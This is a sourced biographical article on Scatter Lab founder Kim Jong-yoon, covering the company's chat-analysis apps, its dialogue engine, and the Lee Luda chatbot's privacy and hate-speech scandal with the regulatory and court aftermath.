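# Kim Jong-yoon, founder of Scatter Lab: a professional biography

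## Kim's early career, Text At and the founding of Scatter Lab

Kim Jong-yoon (김종윤) is a South Korean entrepreneur who founded the Seoul software company Scatter Lab (스캐터랩) in 2011. In November 2026 he was one of its two chief executives. He is known mainly for two products, Lee Luda and Zeta. Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, in December 2020. It withdrew the chatbot within weeks after complaints about offensive replies and the use of private messages, and later brought it back. Zeta lets users chat and play out stories with AI characters. In October 2026, two National Assembly committees called Kim as a witness over worries about teenagers on Zeta, as part of the annual parliamentary audit, in which committees question officials and summon outsiders. He missed the first hearing and gave notice that he would miss the second, citing business trips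 abroad both times (이, 2026, *'제타' 운영사 스캐터랩 대표, 과방위 이어 교육위 국감도 불참*).

The main dates of his career so far:

- August 2011: Kim founds Scatter Lab, on the 8th of the month according to the investor-data page Zonebourse's *Jong-Yoon Kim*.
- 2013: the company officially launches Text At, its first app.
- 23 December 2020: Lee Luda opens on Facebook Messenger, and disappears two weeks later, according to JoongAng Ilbo's *[INTERVIEW] Lee Lu-da 2.0* (2021).
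- Spring 2024: Scatter Lab, by its own account, launches Zeta.
- October 2026: the two audit committees call Kim as a witness.

English-language sources spell his given name in several ways, including Jong-youn, JongYoun and Jong Yoon. He is not the Kim Jong-yoon who became an executive of the travel-booking company Yanolja, though their names are also the same in Korean.

### From Yonsei University to a start-up

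Students at Singapore Management University profiled Kim in a 2015 wiki page, *1415T2g1 South Korea/Project Teams/Team 5/Companies/TextAt*, while preparing for a study trip to South Korea. They emailed him that February and he replied with interest, so parts of the page may come from Kim himself. Other parts draw on press interviews.

According to the students' account, Kim graduated from Yonsei University in Seoul in 2011 "with an MBA and second major in Sociology". "MBA" is probably a mistake for a bachelor's degree in business administration, since a second major normally belongs to an undergraduate degree and the same page describes Text At as a university project from his last semester. beSUCCESS, a Korean start-up news site, also reports that he worked on it in a dorm room as a college student. Within sociology, he liked the mathematical branch, which uses equations and statistics to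 model social ties.

As a student, Kim also interned at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs from June 2008 to June 2009, according to the SMU profile, and in March 2010 became editor-in-chief of Scatterbrain, a web magazine about Korean music. The profile still listed the editorship as current in 2015. It does not connect the magazine to Scatter Lab's name. The company may have been named after the magazine, since the two names begin alike and Scatterbrain came first by seventeen months, but this is a guess.

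Kim got the idea for Text At when he wanted to know how a particular girl felt about him. He thought their messages might hold signals that he could pick up more systematically than in face-to-face conversation, so he started working on an algorithm to find them. According to beSUCCESS, the first intended users were shy teenagers with the same question.

A government grant turned the project into a company. The team won it "almost by chance" when its members had to think about jobs. In the students' account, Kim had to choose between a post at a conglomerate and the start-up. But in the beSUCCESS account, the team was still wondering whether to apply to the chaebols, the large family-controlled groups that dominate the South Korean economy, so Kim may never have had an offer to turn down. Either way, the conglomerate was the respectable choice. The beSUCCESS writer, an angel investor, cites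 a survey in which 80 to 90 per cent of Korean parents disapproved of entrepreneurship as a career for their children. The writer adds that grants at the time suited hardware firms better than software firms, and that young companies could find little other help.

Neither account gives the size of the grant or the agency that paid it. The accounts are also not independent, and the story of the grant and the career choice is in effect Kim's own. The students list a beSUCCESS article among their references and repeat Kim's remark in the interview about there being "no better time in Korea's history" to be an entrepreneur.

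### The founding team

Kim first recruited two friends from high school, Lim Jae-pil and Jang Joo-ho, both of whom the SMU students list as developers. The third co-founder, Hwang Sung-gu (황성구), became chief technology officer (CTO). According to the students, Kim thought Hwang was a good fit because he had worked on large server projects for mail and messaging at Daum, the web portal that later merged with KakaoTalk's owner.

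Chance plays a larger part in Hwang's own account, which he gave in an interview of about 2022, 요즘IT's *[인터뷰] 황성구 스캐터랩 CTO “관계의 가치를 기술로 구현하고 싶은 분들을 환영합니다*. He had left Daum to prepare a start-up of his own, and in 2011 he happened to take the room next to Kim's in a support centre for new companies in Gwangjin-gu, a district of Seoul. He said they had not been friends before then, though people tend to assume they were. Kim was testing Text At as a website at the time. Word of mouth had brought in so many visitors that the site crashed, and nobody on the team had ever run a commercial service, so Kim asked Hwang for help. Hwang, who wanted a break anyway, decided to help for exactly one month, and they merged their offices.

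His background suited the problem. In four years on Hanmail, Daum's email service, he had built spam filters and systems that spread heavy traffic across many machines. He stayed and later led the engineering of Lee Luda.

Hwang told 요즘IT that he joined in 2012 as co-founder and CTO, some months after the company's founding date, so "co-founder" seems to describe his standing in the company rather than his presence when it began. Sources also differ on Kim's title. Zonebourse calls him the founder and JoongAng Ilbo calls him "CEO and co-founder", but both can be right.

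### Chat logs and Text At

KakaoTalk, now South Korea's dominant messaging app, had launched only in March 2010, according to its owner, Kakao. Within a few years most young Koreans had a smartphone (97 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, according to beSUCCESS), and much early courtship happened by text.

KakaoTalk users can export a conversation as a text file, or chat log, that gives the sender, time and words of each message. Because the user supplies the file, an outside company can analyse it without any arrangement with Kakao. The file also includes the other person's messages, even if only the user has chosen to share them. This mattered a great deal later, when Scatter Lab trained Lee Luda on KakaoTalk conversations from users of another of its apps, as Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*.

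Text At (텍스트앳) analysed one message log at a time. According to the SMU students, the user answered a few background questions and then uploaded a thread from the messaging apps KakaoTalk or Line. The software returned graphs and a report on the state of the user's relationship with the other person. Users could pay for a more thorough report.

According to the app's store description, reproduced in AppGoblin's *카톡감정분석! 텍스트앳*, users got scores for the other person's affection, affinity and intimacy, a reading of that person's current emotional state, charts of how the feelings had changed by day, week and month, and a badge summing up the relationship. The app also showed the topics of the conversation, the expressions each person used most and the number of characters they typed. The team's reasoning was that people write differently to a close friend, to someone they have just met on a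 blind date and to someone they care about, even when the content is the same, and it said it had worked out from real messages how the difference shows.

To illustrate the method, suppose Min writes to Seo at 21:00, "Did you get home?" Seo answers at 21:02, "Yes! Just now. Did you eat?" Min replies "Yes" at 21:12, and a minute later Seo asks, "What did you have?"

A program can calculate some features from reply times and simple counts, without understanding the messages. Seo took two minutes to reply the first time and one minute the second, an average of a minute and a half, while Min took ten minutes. Seo's two messages are 27 and 18 characters long, an average of 22.5, while Min's are 17 and 3, an average of 10. Seo also asked two questions, and Min asked one. Seo looks keener than Min on all of these measures.

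It could easily be wrong. Min may have been washing up, and Seo may write to everybody like this. Four messages are too few to tell, but a few thousand will average out interruptions like that. Seo's general habits are harder to account for, since a single log shows only how Seo writes to Min. The program needs a great many other logs to compare Seo with other people.

How closely this matches the real software is uncertain. Text At's own description mentions character counts. The SMU students' list for Ginger, the company's next app, includes reply time and message length, and Text At probably used them too. But Scatter Lab's public descriptions do not include the formula that turned such measurements into an affection score.

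The students write that the team had analysed 1.2 billion messages, including stickers and emoticons, and was confident that the system could accurately predict the emotional patterns in a conversation. The message count is plausible, because AppGoblin estimates about 848,000 installs over the app's life. That makes some 1,400 messages per install, which two people who text every day could exchange in a few weeks. Training a model to recognise affection requires logs in which the people's feelings are already known, and the students do not explain where the team got them. The background questions may have supplied some of this information. The students also give no error rate, so the accuracy claim rests on the company's own confidence. Users were lukewarm, with about 5,100 ratings averaging 2.83 out of 5, though ratings may reflect crashes, prices or unwelcome results as much as mistakes.

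Text At officially launched in 2013, after what the students call two years of struggle with the analysis model. It evidently had users well before it was finished, since Hwang remembers crowds on the test website in 2011. The students also mention support "within KakaoTalk", which more likely means popularity among its users than backing from the company; beSUCCESS credits recommendations on social networks. According to the same interview, the paid features gave the firm a positive balance sheet fairly quickly, though Kim gave no revenue figure and pointed out that everyone was on a small start-up salary.

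### Ginger and the plans for Japan

Text At answered a question that people tend to ask once or twice. Kim wanted to move on from it by the time of the beSUCCESS interview, which mentions Twitter's IPO and so dates from about the end of 2013 or soon after. The data had persuaded the team that a snapshot of a relationship wasn't enough and that couples wanted help as their relationship changed. This meant serving a different customer, someone already in a relationship who might use the service every day.

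Ginger came out in 2015. Scatter Lab made it with VCNC, the company behind Between, a messaging app exclusively for couples. Users logged in with their Between accounts and the software read their conversations in real time, so they didn't have to upload a file. The SMU students compare it to Google Now, an assistant of the time that showed useful cards on a phone before the owner asked for them. Ginger recorded keywords, locations, topics, reply times and message lengths, made cards from what the partner had said, and sent them to the user as notifications. In a hypothetical case, if one partner wrote that she would love to see Jeju in the spring, the other might later get a card about Jeju.

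beSUCCESS described more of its functions in a report on an early investment in the company. Ginger could alert a user when negative expressions in the chat were increasing, or when it was past the other person's bedtime. It saved ideas about where to go and what to do in a wishlist, and it suggested ways to respond to the partner's mood. The same report credits Ginger with generating emotional replies of its own, which would make it a forerunner of the company's chatbots. That is doubtful, because every example in the report is an alert, a list or a piece of advice, and the students describe only cards.

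Kim said the inspiration was *Her*, the film in which a man falls in love with an artificial intelligence. The film may explain the idea of a companion that is always listening. The team turned towards couples because of what it had seen earlier in Text At's data.

Japan was in the company's plans throughout these years. An American accelerator, a programme that trains and funds young companies, had invited the team to Silicon Valley, but according to the beSUCCESS interview they preferred to keep their momentum in Korea and grow within Asia. They were talking to older Korean app companies that already had Japanese branches. In 2015 the SMU students wrote that Scatter Lab was gradually expanding towards Japan, with the United States and China to follow, and beSUCCESS reported that it planned to add Japanese and English to Ginger by working with other messaging services. Reply times can be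 measured the same way in any language, but identifying topics, moods and negative expressions in Japanese would have required large numbers of Japanese chats. Neither the students nor beSUCCESS reports a Japanese release of either app.

Ginger seems to have faded out without much notice. In about 2022, Hwang told 요즘IT that he had worked on Text At, the dating-advice app Science of Love, a self-care app called Blimp, and then Lee Luda, but he didn't list Ginger. By then the company had three product teams, for Lee Luda, Blimp and Science of Love, and none for Ginger.

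## Science of Love, the Ping-pong engine and the first investors

Scatter Lab's first two apps analysed people's conversations and reported the results. By 2019 the company was also building software that could converse. Kim gave part of the reason in August 2015, when he told beSUCCESS that he would use a new investment to move beyond services for couples, though he was still talking about analysing chats. Hwang, the chief technology officer, later described a broader motive to 요즘IT. He said that he and Kim often discussed "the value of relationships", and that everyone needs a good friend but not everyone has one, a need technology had hardly tried to meet. Lee Luda was the company's main product by then, so hindsight may have influenced his account. Hwang dated his own work on the technology for Lee Luda to 2019.

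The chat logs also made the change easier. Unlike a program that estimates affection, a program that writes replies can learn from almost any log, because a person's actual reply follows nearly every message.

### Science of Love

Most of those logs came through Science of Love (연애의 과학), a dating-advice app that also analysed users' chats. It probably launched after August 2015, when beSUCCESS described Ginger as the company's current service. It outlasted Ginger. In about 2022, 요즘IT described the Science of Love team's job as helping people have happy and rewarding love lives.

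The data Science of Love collected is the best measure of its reach. *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a survey of Scatter Lab's technology by a researcher at Hanyang University in Seoul, reports that the app collected 10 billion KakaoTalk messages in Korean and 1 billion messages in Japanese from Line, the main messaging app in Japan. The Korean total is more than eight times the 1.2 billion messages that the Text At team had analysed by 2015. If a typical upload held 10,000 messages, the Korean total would have required about a million uploads. The Line messages also suggest that Science of Love found users in Japan, where Kim had wanted to expand since Text At.

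The Korean collection existed by 2019. That year, Kim Jun-seong (김준성, 2019) gave a talk at the programming conference PyCon Korea, *100억건의 카카오톡 데이터로 똑똑한 일상대화 인공지능 만들기*, on building an everyday-conversation AI from 10 billion KakaoTalk messages. The figure matches Yoon's, so the talk was very likely about the same archive. A central dispute over Lee Luda was later whether the people in those chats had agreed to this use.

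### What Ping-pong learned from the chats

Ping-pong (핑퐁) was the name of Scatter Lab's dialogue engine and of the team that built it. The team worked on "open-domain" dialogue, meaning conversation about any topic. Yoon lists three reasons why small talk is harder for a program than a task like booking a table. The speaker often has no clear purpose, so many replies would do. There is no limit to the background knowledge a reply may need. And researchers seldom have enough real conversations to learn from. Science of Love largely solved that shortage for Scatter Lab.

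In 2019 the team built Dialogue-BERT, a language model based on BERT, which Google had released the year before. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learned from raw chats to predict hidden words and to identify whether one passage actually followed another. In the second stage, fine-tuning, it learned the specific task of matching messages with replies.

The team found that pretraining on dialogue alone worked best. Yoon compares a Korean Wikipedia entry with a KakaoTalk chat to show why ordinary text might be a poor substitute. The entry, on the sixteenth-century admiral Yi Sun-sin, is full of dates, official titles and Chinese characters. In the chat, two hungry people agree to go out for spicy rice cakes, using odd spellings, typed laughter and hardly any complete sentences. A model trained mostly on encyclopaedias has had few examples of this kind of language.

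Before a chat reached the model, software split it into tokens, which were words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The team added a marker between one person's turn and the next, and also labelled each token with the turn it belonged to. Without these, "Are you hungry?" and "Yes" could look like one person's message.

The 2019 model read up to five turns at a time, within a limit of 48 tokens. In 2020 the team raised these limits to ten turns and 128 tokens, and enlarged the model from about 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to about 400 million. The earlier exercise about passages was replaced with one in which the model had to judge whether two passages were in the right order. This is harder because both passages can be about the same topic, so the model can no longer rely on a shared topic to find the answer.

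The amount of training text grew even faster. Yoon gives the 2019 figure as 50 gigabytes in one place and 32 in another, and the 2020 figure as 400. The 2019 text came to 6.5 billion tokens. Since every message contains at least one token, the first model cannot have trained on all 10 billion messages. The 2020 model may have trained on nearly all of them, because 400 gigabytes spread over 10 billion messages is 40 bytes each, or about 13 Korean characters, a believable length for a chat message.

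Seunghwan Hong, an engineer on the team, wrote about training models on TPUs, Google's specialised chips for machine learning, and preparing the data for them. Data conversion slowed down when there was a lot of text to clean, but custom code cut one step from 4.7 milliseconds to 17 microseconds, making it about 270 times faster.

### How it picked a reply

In 2019, Ping-pong chose its replies from a stored set, a method called retrieval, rather than writing new ones. Baek (백, 2019) described this as Ping-pong's method at the time in a company seminar that June, *Multi-Turn Response Selection for Chatbots with Deep Attention Matching Network*, but did not name any business that used the engine. Baek explained the task in general terms. A model learns a function g(c, r), where c is the conversation so far and r is a stored reply, from examples labeled 1 if r really followed c and 0 if it did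 not. When a new message comes in, the program calculates g for the stored replies and sends the one with the highest score.

Much depends on how far back c goes. Baek, one of the team's machine-learning engineers, gave the example of a friend who says a place was perfect and totally recommends it, and another person who replies that they want to go too. From those two messages alone, the place might be a restaurant or a holiday destination. Only an earlier message, in which the friend mentions eating a hamburger there for lunch, makes it clear. A single-turn system looks only at the last message and can't make that connection, while a multi-turn system can because it looks at several earlier messages.

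Baek's seminar reviewed a published multi-turn model that was less accurate on short messages, because they contain little information. This result was awkward for a company working with KakaoTalk, since chat consists largely of short messages. A model therefore has to get the missing information from the surrounding conversation.

Yoon describes three ways the team used Dialogue-BERT to find a reply. The first compares the user's message with stored messages that already have replies attached. In Yoon's example, the user asks, "What shall we eat tonight?" The stored message "What should we have for dinner?" scores 0.9, "Wow, I'm really hungry" scores 0.6 and "Did you sleep well?" scores 0.01. The program picks the highest-scoring message and sends its attached reply, "How about jjajangmyeon?" (noodles in black bean sauce).

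The second way skips the stored questions and scores each stored reply directly against the user's message. "How about jjajangmyeon?" can then score highest even if no stored question is about dinner. In the third, the model picks one of 1,384 set reactions to the message. If the user asks, "Want to have jjajangmyeon today?", the most likely reaction is "Sounds good", while "Thank you" and "Well done" score much lower.

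The three methods trade off quality against coverage. Yoon rates the comparison of questions highest for quality and lowest for coverage, set reactions lowest for quality and highest for coverage, and direct matching in the middle on both. A reply to nearly the same question will usually fit well, but the store has to contain such a question. A set reaction such as "Sounds good" fits many messages but adds little to any of them. The three methods could therefore make up for one another's weaknesses.

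Speed was also a problem. BERT normally reads the conversation and a candidate reply together, so with 10,000 stored replies it would have to run 10,000 times for each message. Baek pointed out that a model that reads them separately can process the stored replies in advance and save the results, which leaves much less to do while the user waits. BERT could not do this in its usual form, and Baek wondered whether it would cause problems in a live service. The team used BERT anyway, along with distillation, in which a smaller, faster model learns to imitate a larger one.

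By 2020 the team had rebuilt the process in two steps, which Yoon calls "retrieve" and "rank". The program first turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches stored replies with similar numbers. The earlier method relied on shared words, so it would miss the similarity between "I'm starving" and "so hungry". A slower, more thorough model then ranks this small group of replies. The engineers also removed stored replies that were duplicates, were poor or did not suit the chatbot's character.

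### Choosing a reply and writing one

Instead of retrieving a reply, a model can generate a new one. Another company seminar, Scatter Lab's *DeepCopy* (2019), explained generation with the question "What did you eat yesterday?" The model takes in the question as a sequence of words and outputs another sequence, "rice", "ate" and a full stop, which is a natural order in Korean. It learns to reproduce the next message in real chat logs by reducing the difference between its output and what the person wrote.

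A retrieval system might give the same answer, but only if "I ate rice" is already in its store. If the user had asked, "What did you eat in Busan yesterday?", a generator could write a new sentence about Busan's cold noodles, while a retrieval system would have to find an existing one or fall back on "I ate rice."

With retrieval, a company can read through its stored replies and delete the bad ones, whereas a generator may produce a reply that nobody has checked. Yoon adds that a small model can converse well if the store is good, but that the quality then depends entirely on the store, which costs money to maintain. If the store contains real messages and one of them includes somebody's name or address, the system can also send those exact words to a stranger.

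Generating replies was not an easy solution in 2019. Scatter Lab's May seminar *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* (2019) gave the example of a user who says they are going to a particular place later. The team hoped for a reply that recommended something to eat there, but got "Have a good time!" The seminar described such replies as appropriate but short on content. More chat data would not fully solve this, because everyday conversations don't cover every place and film that a user might mention. Even a dataset that covered nearly all of them would be too big to learn from and would contain unnecessary patterns of conversation about similar things.

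The 2020 ranking model addressed the same weakness through retrieval. Its training data included people's judgements of whether a reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. A reply such as "Have a good time!" would rate well for sense but poorly for specificity. Scatter Lab continued to study generation alongside retrieval. In 2023 it reused the engine's name for Pingpong-1, which The Asia Business Daily's *ScatterLab unveils self-developed sLLM 'Pingpong-1' for the first time* (2023) describes as the company's own small language model.

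### The first investors

Scatter Lab's best-documented early investors backed it before any of this work on Ping-pong. On 4 August 2015, beSUCCESS's *Scatter Lab attracts a 1.3B won investment from Softbank Ventures and KTB* (2015) reported the company's series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. SoftBank Ventures, the Korean venture arm of the Japanese group SoftBank, and the Korean firm KTB Network each paid half.

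| Date | Amount | Investors | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2015 | Unknown | Korea Venture Investment Corp | Unknown |
| August 2015 (series A) | 1.3 billion won | SoftBank Ventures and KTB Network, 650 million won each | To expand beyond services for couples |
| 2018 (series B, unconfirmed) | Unknown | NCSoft | Unknown |

Choi Jee Hyun, who led the deal for SoftBank Ventures, expected growing demand for services that could draw useful information from chats and recognise the other person's state of mind. Choi said the business could grow within the chat market and then extend to other kinds of text communication. This case for investing was based on analysis, which Text At and Ginger already did. Choi did not mention software that people would talk to for its own sake, which the company later became known for.

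The first row of the table comes from the student profile from SMU. Korea Venture Investment Corp is a government-backed body that mostly invests in funds run by others, but it has also managed money that matches investments by individual "angel" investors. Scatter Lab may have received its funding from the corporation through such matching.

Scatter Lab lists NCSoft, a large South Korean games company, among its investors, but the date of the investment is less certain. The only source for it is Teaserclub, an investment-data site that records a series B in 2018. If that date is right, NCSoft invested before the 2019 seminars and closer to Scatter Lab's turn towards dialogue than SoftBank did.

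Scatter Lab puts its total funding at 34 million dollars, but much of that came after the 2015 round, which was worth a little over one million dollars at the time. SK Telecom invested 15 billion won in 2023, or about 11.2 million dollars according to Daum's *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*.

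## Lee Luda, its team and its return

Text At and Science of Love used people's chats to give them advice. Scatter Lab then used the chats to build Lee Luda (이루다), a chatbot that talked to strangers. Within three weeks of Luda's launch, the company was in trouble over the chatbot's messages and the use of people's chats to build it.

### The people behind Luda

In *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, a JoongAng Ilbo interview conducted seven months after the withdrawal, 채 (2021) asked Kim why he was still working on the chatbot. He answered that good relationships are rare because people find it hard to look past each other's appearance and social position. He said governments can address social and financial inequality but not "inequality of relationships", meaning that some people have nobody who accepts and encourages them. He thought AI could help fill that gap, and he called the work his vocation.

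His evidence was the letters that users sent after Luda went offline. One user wrote that Luda had wished them a happy birthday when even their parents had not. The letters suggest that some people were attached to the chatbot, but they came from the users who missed it most, and they can't show whether talking to it made people less lonely in the long run.

Kim set this aim and answered for the product in public. Hwang led the engineering and was still chief technology officer when 요즘IT interviewed him in about 2022. Choi Ye-ji, a product manager, joined Kim in the 2021 interview. Neither interview names a head of research or the person who designed Luda's character. The Ping-pong engineers very likely contributed a good deal, since Luda, like their engine, selected its replies from a stored set.

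Hwang said Luda's engineers helped plan features as well as build them. One example was a word-chain game, in which each word starts with the last syllable of the one before. Its developer considered Luda's personality and users' habits from the planning stage, and about 30 per cent of users were playing it by the time Hwang spoke.

### Three weeks on Facebook Messenger

Before the launch, Scatter Lab tested Luda for about six months with some 2,000 people. It picked out biased and violent keywords from their conversations and banned Luda from using them. The company opened the chatbot to the public on 23 December 2020. Kim later said that 820,000 people had talked to it, about 400 times as many as in the pilot. FPF's *South Korea*, an article from an American privacy think tank, puts the number at more than 750,000 in less than a month.

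Some of these users set out to abuse it. According to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), posts on online boards had titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave" and included screenshots of sexual conversations. In other screenshots, Luda insulted minorities. It responded to the word "lesbian" with "I really hate them, they look disgusting". FPF also mentions complaints about racist and ableist language.

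Kim replied to the criticism on the team's blog on 8 January 2021. He wrote that he had expected the controversy, because the company's earlier services had made it obvious that people would behave unacceptably towards an AI, whatever their own gender or the AI's. He admitted that a keyword filter could not stop every inappropriate conversation. He planned to use hostile messages as training material, with the first results due by the end of March. He suggested that Luda, like a person, would take a while to socialise properly.

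The reply about lesbians shows why keywords were not enough. "I really hate them" contains no slur and would be harmless as an answer to a question about mosquitoes. It is offensive because of the message before it. Kim made a similar point to 채 that August, saying that "I don't like that person" could be discriminatory or not depending on the context.

He also rejected comparisons with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down within 16 hours in 2016 after users trained it to make racist remarks. Kim said users could not corrupt Luda in the same way because it did not immediately learn from its conversations. The difference was real, but it was a weak defence, because if Luda had not picked up its hostility from its new users, the most likely source was the material Scatter Lab had given it.

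One prominent critic was Lee Jae-woong, who founded Daum, Hwang's former employer. Choi reported his criticism on 9 January, the day after Kim's post, in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*. Lee wanted the company to suspend Luda and bring it back only after it had passed minimum tests for discrimination and hate, according to Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*. He argued that AI is not neutral, because people choose its design and data, so people must also check the results. Kim also acknowledged that Luda had faults, but he was prepared to correct them while the public used it.

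Critics also objected to the persona. In January, Kim said the company was considering both male and female chatbots and the female one had been ready first. In August, he told 채 that people wrongly imagined a group of misogynistic men in their thirties inventing an obedient young woman. He said the developers, including Choi Ye-ji, were women in their twenties and thirties who cared about women's rights. This is a fair reply to a claim about who made Luda but a weaker one to the complaint about the product, since Kim had expected users to harass the chatbot and the company still launched it as a 20-year-old woman.

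Scatter Lab suspended Luda on 12 January, 20 days after the launch. In an apology quoted in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (채, 2021), the company said that the offensive comments did not reflect its own position and promised to improve the service. By then the chats used to build Luda had become a second scandal. The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, was concerned with this second scandal and opened its investigation on the day of the suspension.

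### How private chats reached the chatbot

The regulator found that Scatter Lab had used the chats in two ways. First, it trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 users of Text At and Science of Love, an average of nearly 16,000 per user. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) gives a total of 100 billion, probably a mistranslation of the Korean 100억, which means 10 billion.

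Second, it built a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and Luda picked its replies from these. This made Luda sound convincing for its age, but it also means the insult to lesbians may have originally been a private message from one woman.

Scatter Lab argued that users of the two apps had consented to this use of their data by logging in, which the company treated as agreement to the apps' privacy policies. Those policies listed "new service development" among the uses of personal data. By this reasoning, someone who used the apps to find out whether a blind date liked them had also agreed to let their data be used to develop a chatbot.

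Users who uploaded their chats to Science of Love could at least read its policy, but the other people in those chats had not agreed to anything. They may never have heard of the app, even though they probably wrote about half of the messages. In January 2021, Asia Economy listed the lack of proper consent from users' partners among the main issues.

Scatter Lab and the regulator also disagreed about how well the company had protected people's identities. According to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, the company said that its reply database consisted of separate, de-identified sentences, and that there was no risk at all of a leak from its model because it stored only numerical patterns. Kim told 채 that the team had removed all letters and numbers from the database to keep out passwords, account numbers and addresses. He presumably meant Latin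 letters, since removing Korean letters would have left no Korean text.

A filter of that kind catches a phone number but misses "Minji, I'm outside your flat in Seongsu", which in Korean can be written without digits or Latin letters. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had done nothing to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training chats. Kim may have been describing only the reply database. But Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, writes that the regulator also faulted the company for sharing chats from that database without pseudonymising them (removing or replacing whatever could identify a person without further information).

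It is harder to establish whether Luda exposed anyone. Oh writes in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that the use of private conversations led to unintended disclosures of personal details. When 채 asked whether the old Luda had repeated its database exactly, Kim did not answer directly. He said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were either manipulated or "mosaics", perhaps meaning images with parts blurred out. That count came from the company and leaves one screenshot unexplained.

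The evidence is firmer for a leak on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab published AI models there together with 1,431 real KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. The company admitted that test samples had ended up in the public code and that its automatic filter for real names had missed some of them.

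### The regulator's decision

On 28 April 2021 the regulator announced that Scatter Lab had broken the Personal Information Protection Act in eight ways. It was the first time South Korea had punished an AI company for careless handling of personal data, according to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The central finding was that "new service development" was too vague for people to foresee a chatbot that learned from their messages and repeated them. The company had therefore used the data beyond the purpose for which it collected them. Publishing the messages on GitHub was a separate violation.

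Several of the other findings concerned the older apps and had little to do with AI. Scatter Lab had:

- collected data about children under 14 without a guardian's consent
- processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent
- kept the data of people who had closed their accounts
- failed to delete, or store separately, the data of users who had been inactive for more than a year.

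FPF puts the number of children at more than 200,000 across the two apps and Luda, none of which checked a user's age at sign-up. These failures make it harder to see the affair as a single misjudgement about a new technology, because the company would have had to delete the data of closed accounts even if it had never built a chatbot.

The penalty was 103.3 million won (about $92,900), consisting of a 55.5 million won surcharge and 47.8 million won in administrative fines. That comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. The regulator also ordered the company to correct its practices. It did not rule on Luda's discriminatory replies, which the privacy law did not cover.

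Its chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said the experts it consulted had disagreed and that the debate had been unusually intense. Part of the difficulty, according to Park, a lawyer at the Korean firm Shin & Kim, is that Korean law lets companies use pseudonymised data to develop new services, but finding every personal detail in billions of free-form messages is practically impossible. He suggested that the law should not punish companies for details they miss without intent or gross negligence. His concern is reasonable for a company that has tried hard to clean its data, but less so for Scatter Lab, which the regulator found had left the training chats as they were.

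Scatter Lab accepted the decision, said it felt a heavy social responsibility and promised to carry out the corrections. When 채 said in the interview that people might still feel the data were personal even if the use was legal, Kim agreed and said that no amount of filtering would be enough if users could not accept it.

### The users' lawsuit

The users also sued. Early in 2021, 286 people signed up on a website for joint lawsuits, and the law firm Taerim represented them, according to Kang in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. They waited more than four years for a ruling.

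On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the court found no clear and meaningful consent. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that training the model was "scientific research", which does not require consent. It ordered the company to pay between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person (roughly 73 to 292 dollars).

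Scatter Lab appealed, Lee (2025) reported that July in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal. If all 286 people had stayed in the case and won the maximum, the company would owe about 114 million won, only slightly more than the regulator's penalty. Paying all 600,000 users even the minimum would cost 60 billion won, or nearly 44 million dollars, more than the 34 million that Scatter Lab says it has raised from investors. That is an extreme case, since most of those users never sued and may now be too late.

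### Rebuilding the chatbot

In January 2021, Scatter Lab announced it would discard Luda's database and model. By August, according to the company, it had erased all the databases and conversations collected to develop the chatbot. It had also rewritten the terms of Science of Love and was asking users for permission again. Kim said the new de-identification process was stricter than the government's recommendations and that outside experts evaluated it regularly. Under the new terms, Min, who uploads the chat, can clearly agree or refuse, but Seo can't unless the company finds a way to ask her as well.

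The largest technical change was that Luda would write new sentences instead of picking from real ones. Kim explained to 채 that Luda would take only a hint from the data. If it had learned "I'm still doing this", for example, it might write "I'm working hard." This removes the most direct way for one person's messages to reach another person's phone. A language model can still memorise and reproduce parts of its training text, so the data still need careful cleaning.

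Because staff could no longer check Luda's replies in advance, the company put more work into the training data. It wrote guidelines that drew on government rules, research on AI ethics and current social norms, and three people judged whether each piece of data was discriminatory. Kim acknowledged that this could reduce bias but not eliminate it, since even scholars disagree about what counts as discrimination. He also planned to consult ethics experts and run tests with members of the public.

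Luda returned in October 2022 on Nutty, Scatter Lab's own messaging app. 이 reported that month that the developers said the new engine would make Luda friendlier but less predictable. By "less predictable" they probably meant livelier conversation, but it was an odd quality to advertise, because Luda had gone offline over replies its makers had not foreseen.

A year later, Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* compared Luda with ChatGPT. When a user complained of not even having time to eat, ChatGPT suggested simple meals and planning ahead. Luda replied, "Tell your boss to come out, people need to eat." By then Scatter Lab had also released the male chatbot that Kim had mentioned in January 2021, an art student called Kang Daon. The company counted about two million users in total, which shows that the scandal had not put people off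 but doesn't measure how safe the replies were.

Scatter Lab also helped develop rules for the industry. In September 2023, KISO (2023), the self-regulation body of South Korea's internet companies, published what it called the country's first ethics guidelines written specifically for chatbots by a private organisation. Scatter Lab sat on its new-technology committee with Naver, Kakao and other chatbot makers. Members apply the guidelines voluntarily, but civic groups had called for clear legal rules in January 2021, Asia Economy reported, arguing that ethical behaviour should not depend on companies' goodwill.

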